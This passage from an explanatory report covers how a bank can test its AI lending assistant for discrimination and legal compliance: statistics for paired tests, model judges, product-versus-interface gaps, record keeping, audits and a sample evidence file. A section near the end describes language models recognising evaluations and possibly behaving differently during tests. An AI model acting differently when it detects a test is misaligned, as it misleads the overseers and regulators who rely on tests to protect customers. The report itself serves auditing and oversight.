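where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent when there is no real gap (5 percent significance). The 0.84 gives the tester an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap if it exists (80 percent power). For 10 and 12 percent, the answer is about 3,800 prompts per group. A gap of four points would need only about 1,000 per group, but a gap of one point would need almost 15,000.

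The formula assumes that the two groups' prompts are unrelated. A test that uses matched prompts can need far fewer of them. Suppose the assistant discourages both versions of the customer in 9 percent of pairs, only the Black customer in 3 percent and only the white customer in 1 percent. The rates are still 12 and 10 percent, but about 780 pairs are enough, because most of what makes an enquiry difficult affects both versions equally. The reduction is smaller if the model's answers vary a lot at random.

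Showing that violations are rare takes many trials. If the true violation rate is *p*, the chance of finding none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 3,000 trials, that chance is 5 percent when *p* is about 0.1 percent. A bank that finds no violations in 3,000 trials can therefore be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 0.1 percent, or 1,000 violations per million conversations. Lowering that bound to ten per million would take about 300,000 trials without a violation.

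The trials also have to be independent, and in test sets they often aren't. Suppose a tester writes 100 enquiries and has a model reword each one 30 times. If the assistant always handles all 30 versions of an enquiry the same way, the tester has in effect run 100 trials rather than 3,000, and the bound is 3 percent rather than 0.1 percent. The result also applies only to the kind of conversation in the sample. Some models follow a rule in ordinary conversations but break it when a user mentions a deadline, so the bank should report results for ordinary and pressured conversations separately.

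Testing many groups makes false alarms more likely. A bank that makes 20 unrelated comparisons at 5 percent significance has a 64 percent chance of finding at least one false gap when no real ones exist. The bank can require stronger evidence from each comparison or use new prompts to repeat any test that fails. It shouldn't rerun a failed test until it passes.

### The four-fifths ratio

US federal agencies adopted a simpler check for employment in 1978. They divided each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, and generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. If an employer hires 30 percent of Black applicants and 50 percent of white applicants, the ratio is 0.6.

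Lenders and tenant-screening companies sometimes use the ratio of approval rates too, but the main federal housing and lending statutes don't treat meeting its threshold as a safe harbour. A high ratio can also hide a large difference in refusals. A bank that approves 98 percent of white applicants and 94 percent of Black applicants has a ratio of 0.96, but it refuses Black applicants three times as often. With very few applicants, the ratio can be low by chance. If a landlord accepts three of four white applicants and two of four Black applicants, the ratio is 0.67, and one different decision would have made it 1.

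A lender that rejects even one person because of her race has committed disparate treatment and broken the law, even if its ratio is above 0.8. The ratio is best used to decide where to look first, alongside approval rates, refusal rates and a calculation of how much of the difference could be due to chance.

### Using a model as the judge

Companies increasingly use a second model to judge whether the first one followed the rules, because people can't read a million conversations. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) used this method to check whether developers' models follow the developers' own published guidelines. The researchers took 118 statements from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google documents and had GPT-4.1 write test prompts for each. They kept 20 prompts per statement, 2,360 in all, and ran them on 16 models. Other models then judged whether each answer complied.

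Averaged over three judges, Claude 3.7 Sonnet complied with Anthropic's guidelines 84 percent of the time, GPT-4.1 complied with OpenAI's 74 percent of the time (the paper's introduction gives 79), and Gemini 2.0 Flash complied with Google's 64 percent of the time. GPT-4.1 scored lower on some relevant statements in OpenAI's guidelines, including the one on regulated advice. These models are long out of date. The researchers also chose prompts to produce a mixture of good and bad answers, so the scores don't measure how often the models break the guidelines in ordinary conversations.

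The judges differed systematically, with Gemini relatively lenient and GPT-4.1 relatively harsh. Both slightly favoured their own answers under their own developers' guidelines. Ahmed and colleagues also found that a judge could mark a sensible answer as a violation because the guideline was badly worded. A bank that asks a judge whether its assistant "discouraged" a customer could have the same problem, so it needs to define the word, with examples, before it counts violations.

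Compliance is also difficult to check because lawyers disagree. For *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 mini write 120 extracts from the technical documents of imaginary high-risk AI systems, including credit-scoring systems. Three people with legal training scored each extract from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to comply with one article of the EU AI Act. Marino and colleagues describe their agreement as moderate, at 0.651 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

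Ten models then scored the same extracts. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within one point of the experts' median on 113 of the 120. O3 mini, the weakest, rated compliance higher than the experts on 54.2 percent of the extracts and lower on 1.7 percent. GPT-4o also tended to rate compliance too high. Telling it to be harsh reduced this tendency but made its scores less accurate in other ways.

The experts disagreed most about risk management in a credit-scoring system, which they scored 1, 5 and 5. The median is 5, so a model that also answered 5 would count as exactly right, even though one of the three experts thought the system very probably broke the law. A lender that uses a model as a judge should keep such disagreements visible and send those cases to a lawyer. These models also judged only documents, and a bank can describe an excellent oversight process on paper without ever carrying it out.

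*An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* (Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault, October 2026) presents ComplianceAgent, which uses the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B to score French texts against thirteen Canadian, Quebec, municipal and international legal documents. ComplianceAgent classified all 15 test texts correctly, but with such a small sample, its true accuracy could be as low as 80 percent. Only five of the texts were lawful, so its true accuracy on lawful texts could be as low as 57 percent, and it might wrongly flag many lawful documents.

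The test was also easy. A language model wrote the texts as statements by invented governments, and one of the unlawful ones announced a total embargo on medicine, including essential medicine for civilians. Every unlawful text scored 0.05 or less and every lawful one 0.88 or more, so the study offers no evidence on borderline cases, the ones a bank would pay for help with. The agent gave the model the same short summary of the legal documents every time instead of looking up the law relevant to each text, and the model may not have needed even that summary to recognise the violations. Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault acknowledge most of these limits and conclude that the result shows the software works but doesn't measure its accuracy in realistic conditions.

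### When the judge makes the same mistake

If a model doesn't recognise indirect steering when it writes, a similar model may not recognise it when it judges. Suppose the assistant breaks a rule in 20 of 1,000 conversations. A judge that catches 90 percent of violations and wrongly flags 1 percent of lawful conversations will flag about 28, of which 18 are real. If the bank knows both of the judge's error rates, it can work backwards to the true rate:

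true rate = (share flagged − false-flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-flag rate)

The estimated violation rate is (2.8 − 1) ÷ (90 − 1), or about 2 percent. If 15 of the 20 violations are hints that neither model recognises, the judge flags about 15 conversations. A bank that believes its judge catches 90 percent of violations will then calculate a rate of about 0.5 percent, a quarter of the true rate, and a larger sample won't correct the error.

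Choosing a judge model from a different developer helps somewhat, but models from different companies learn from much of the same text and may make the same mistakes. Lawyers should label a random sample of conversations without seeing the judge's verdicts. The sample must include conversations the judge passed, because lawyers who read only the flagged ones won't find the violations it missed. Real violations are rare, so the bank should also add some written by its lawyers to the sample.

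A program can check compliance with some rules without a judge. It can compare two dates to see whether the bank sent a notice within 30 days, or read a tool's log to see whether the assistant opened the wrong patient's file. Researchers who planted tracer text in medical records checked logs this way.

### Testing the product people use

Developers' test results describe models rather than the products customers talk to. In autumn 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven AI products on questions voters ask. Gardner (2026) reported in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9 percent of the answers they gave in October about how to vote were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

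When NPR covered the test in November, Anthropic told the broadcaster that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, which other companies use to connect their software to the model. The nonprofit replied that it had got similar results on the web version. Its October summary doesn't break down the errors by interface, so it can't settle the dispute.

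Both positions are plausible. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* describes a similar argument in 2024, when Meta and Google objected to a test of their developer interfaces. Reporters then put six of the questions to the consumer products. Meta's and Google's chatbots referred voters to other sources instead of giving wrong answers, and Claude and ChatGPT did better on some questions than they had through the developer interfaces. For example, GPT-4 had answered through the developer interface that a voter could wear a MAGA hat to the polls in Texas, while the consumer chatbots more accurately explained that Texas bans clothing promoting a candidate near a polling place.

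A system can also be less accurate in its chat product than through its developer interface. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical questions through both to seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google between March and May 2026. Across nine tests, accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the developer interface. On a test of social bias, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 92.8 percent and GPT-5.3 Instant 91.5 percent through the developer interface, but in the chat product GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 90.8 percent and GPT-5.3 Instant 93.9 percent. A deployer choosing the less biased model would therefore have chosen differently depending on which interface it tested.

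Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce the chat products by adding publicly circulated versions of their system prompts, but the average size of the gap fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Both figures exceed 3.4 because gaps in opposite directions don't cancel out here. The researchers couldn't confirm that both routes led to exactly the same model, so some of the difference may come from the model and not the product around it, though the cause hardly matters to a bank deciding what to test.

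The same AI model can differ in specific behaviours depending on how people reach it. Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, put 50 patients' questions to OpenAI's models three times each through routes that included the developer interface and ChatGPT. GPT-5.3 asked for more information in 54 percent of answers through the developer interface and 76 percent in ChatGPT. With GPT-5.4, the pattern reversed, to 77 and 52 percent. The medical content differed much less, but the difference in how often the models asked for information matters to a broker, because asking for personal facts is how a general answer about shares starts to become personal advice.

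ChatGPT's special health mode also failed to activate for eight of the 50 questions, all of which were about someone else's health. A parent asking about a child might therefore not get this mode, and a tester who used only first-person questions would have missed the problem. Pu and colleagues want regulators to require developers to give researchers a way to test the consumer product at scale.

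A bank can test without waiting for that, because it controls its own website. It should send test enquiries through the page its customers use, with its system prompt, search tools and filters switched on, and block only the last step so that no test becomes a real application. It should also test in every language it serves. In the voting study, 32 percent of questions in Spanish got a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14 percent of the same questions in English. In lending, a similar gap could lead to a claim of national-origin discrimination.

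The bank should publish its definition of an error along with the rate. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), by ISD, a research group that studies online disinformation, found that 29 percent of chatbots' answers to general voting questions in English were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated. Without the incomplete and unclear answers, the figure was 12 percent, and ISD considered all of those answers capable of misleading voters. In the Innovating for the Public Good study, only 5.9 percent of answers could mislead a voter, although its rate of wrong and outdated answers was close to ISD's. Someone comparing "misleading" answers across the two studies would think one set of chatbots was twice as bad.

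### Records, rule versions and retesting

Tests can indicate how an assistant will probably behave, but a customer who complains needs to know what it did. The main evidence is the deployer's log, which should include the conversation, the rules in use, the model, the system prompt and any changes a human reviewer made. The deployer can't rely on running the conversation again, because the model may have been withdrawn or may answer differently the second time. The host of ComplianceAgent's first model, for example, withdrew it during development.

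Rules need version numbers and dates. If a customer complains in December about a conversation on 20 July 2026, a bank must show that its assistant was using the version of Regulation B that still had the effects test. Overwriting the old text would destroy that proof. The bank should also store the logs where the staff who run the assistant can't edit them, or an examiner will have little reason to trust them.

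Regulation B already requires lenders to keep most consumer application records for 25 months, but people whom the assistant discourages may never apply. Unless the bank also keeps conversations that ended without an application, it will have no record of the people the ban on discouragement protects. Keeping every conversation forever creates another risk, because the logs contain bankruptcies, illnesses and family details that someone could steal. A bank might keep full conversations for as long as a customer could sue, and after that keep only totals.

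An update can make old test results useless. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbots, warns that companies make many changes without announcing them, so a model may behave differently next month under the same name. Newer models don't always comply better, and in *SpecEval*, GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's guidelines less closely than the older GPT-4o did. The product can change even if the model doesn't. Around 2 February 2026, during the research for States United's *AI and Elections*, Google began replacing written answers with lists of links, more often for election questions than for some others.

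A bank should rerun its tests whenever the developer announces an update or the bank edits its prompt, rules or tools. It can add a small daily check to catch unannounced changes. A check of 60 varied prompts has a 95 percent chance of revealing a fault that affects one answer in 20, but only a 45 percent chance if the fault affects one in 100. The daily check can reveal a sudden breakdown, but only the full paired test will reveal a slow drift towards favouring one group.

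### Outside auditors and examiners

A company that designs, runs and grades its own tests can choose ones it will pass. An outside auditor should pick the test cases, draw conversations from the logs at random and send enquiries to the live product without warning the company. The auditor also needs to know who paid for the work and what the company put off limits. A bank's customers learn little from an audit of the underlying model alone, but an audit of the finished product may be out of date after the next update.

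Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law that requires employers to publish annual bias audits of certain automated hiring tools. *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study by Wright and colleagues, checked 391 employers and found published audits from 18. The law gives employers much discretion over whether their tools are covered, so an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law or exempt.

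Examiners have more power than auditors because a bank can't refuse to show them its files. In a traditional fair lending examination, they compare applicants the bank narrowly refused with similar ones it approved, and look for help that only some received, such as a chance to explain a late payment. An examiner could check an assistant's logs in the same way, looking for conversations in which it suggested a way around a problem to one customer but only reported the problem to a similar customer.

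Policy determines what examiners look for. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, stopped examining them for disparate impact in July 2025. State officials can still ask about it, as Massachusetts did in the Earnest case. Landlords aren't routinely examined the way banks are, so the evidence in housing usually comes from complaints and testers.

Lenders also have a legal reason to keep some test results private. Regulation B protects a lender's voluntary self-test, which can include paired tests, from use against it in court if the lender corrects the likely violations it finds. The lender can lose that protection by disclosing the results. The rule therefore encourages lenders to test for discrimination but discourages them from sharing the results with customers or other lenders using the same model.

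### Bias checks and privacy law

American mortgage lenders must ask applicants their race so that regulators can monitor lending for discrimination. For most other consumer loans, Regulation B generally forbids lenders to ask, except in self-tests. Analysts often estimate race from an applicant's surname and neighbourhood instead. These estimates are useful for large groups but wrong about many individuals, and the errors can hide or exaggerate a gap between racial groups.

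In Europe, the AI Act's new exception for bias checks eases the conflict with the GDPR, but the bank in Munich would still have to justify collecting personal data by explaining why invented applicants or anonymous data weren't enough.

A bank should begin with paired tests, which are often enough and don't require any real person's race, because the tester invents both customers. Only checking for disparate impact requires data on real applicants, and the bank can keep that data from the assistant and from lending staff. A separate team or an outside auditor can match the data to the lending decisions and report only totals. Even totals can identify people in very small groups, so the bank may have to combine several years of data before reporting on them.

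### When a model recognises the test

In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its diesel cars had software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. The company had designed the software to cheat, but a language model may behave differently in a test without anyone intending it, because artificial prompts resemble evaluations from its training. Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), found that leading models at the time could tell tests from real conversations much better than chance, though not as well as people could.

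Sending matched prompts in separate conversations hides what the tester is comparing, but a model could still recognise each prompt as a test. "I am a 34-year-old Black woman with a credit score of 640" sounds like a benchmark question. Real customers often misspell words, change the subject and mention personal details in passing, such as their church when explaining a late payment.

The best source of realistic prompts is therefore the bank's own log. A tester can take a real conversation, remove anything that identifies the customer, change one characteristic and send both versions through the website. The bank should also compare the violation rate in its tests with the rate in a random sample of real conversations. If lawyers find violations in 1 percent of real conversations and none in 3,000 tests, the tests are missing violations. The model may have detected that they were tests,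 or they may have been too easy. Either way, the bank shouldn't use the test result as evidence that violations are rare.

### An evidence file for one lender's assistant

Here is what the Ohio bank's file might contain at the end of November 2026. All the results are invented.

| What the bank wants to show | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The file describes the product customers used | Dated list of the model, system prompt, rules, tools and filters | Version 14, live since 1 October; rules include the July changes to Regulation B |
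| It handled one refused application lawfully | Conversation, scoring record and letter | Complete on 3 November, refused on the 12th; notice sent on the 14th with the main scoring factors |
| Violations are rare | 3,000 independent enquiries through the website; lawyers read every conversation the judge flagged | 36 flags, 2 confirmed violations; true rate probably below 0.23% |
| The judge works | 400 conversations that two lawyers labelled separately, including 50 violations | Caught 45 of 50; wrongly flagged 4 of 350 |
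| The assistant treats Black and white customers alike | 800 matched pairs, many names | Discouraged only the Black customer in 9 pairs and only the white customer in 7 |
| Loan decisions don't exclude a group without good reason | A year of decisions, with race estimated by a separate team | Approved 62% of Black and 68% of white applicants; ratio 0.91; review of alternatives under way |
| The bank notices changes | Daily check of 60 prompts; full retest after each update | One unannounced change found on 18 November; full retest passed |
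| Known faults | List with owners and deadlines | Answers in Spanish fail three times as often as in English; repair due on 15 January |

The limit of 0.23 percent allows for the two confirmed violations, for chance and for the one violation in ten that the judge misses. The paired test found a gap of 0.25 percentage points, but with 800 pairs the true gap could plausibly be as large as 1.2 points against Black customers or 0.7 points against white ones. The bank can therefore say it found no clear difference, but should not say there is none. The approval ratio passes the four-fifths check, but the bank is still looking for a fairer formula because some of its borrowers live in states where a disparate impact may be unlawful.

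An examiner should look most closely at the two violations. If the assistant told both test customers that the bank would turn them down because of a past bankruptcy, the bank should search its conversations with real customers for the same reply and send a notice to anyone whose application it had unknowingly denied. The file should record how many people were affected and when the bank sent the notices.

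The examiner can test the bank's records by picking ten application numbers and asking for each conversation, along with the rules and model version in force at the time. If the bank can't produce all ten, its other figures deserve less trust. A landlord with six apartments needs to keep only his own conversations, settings and reasons for each rejection if a software supplier runs the tests for him.
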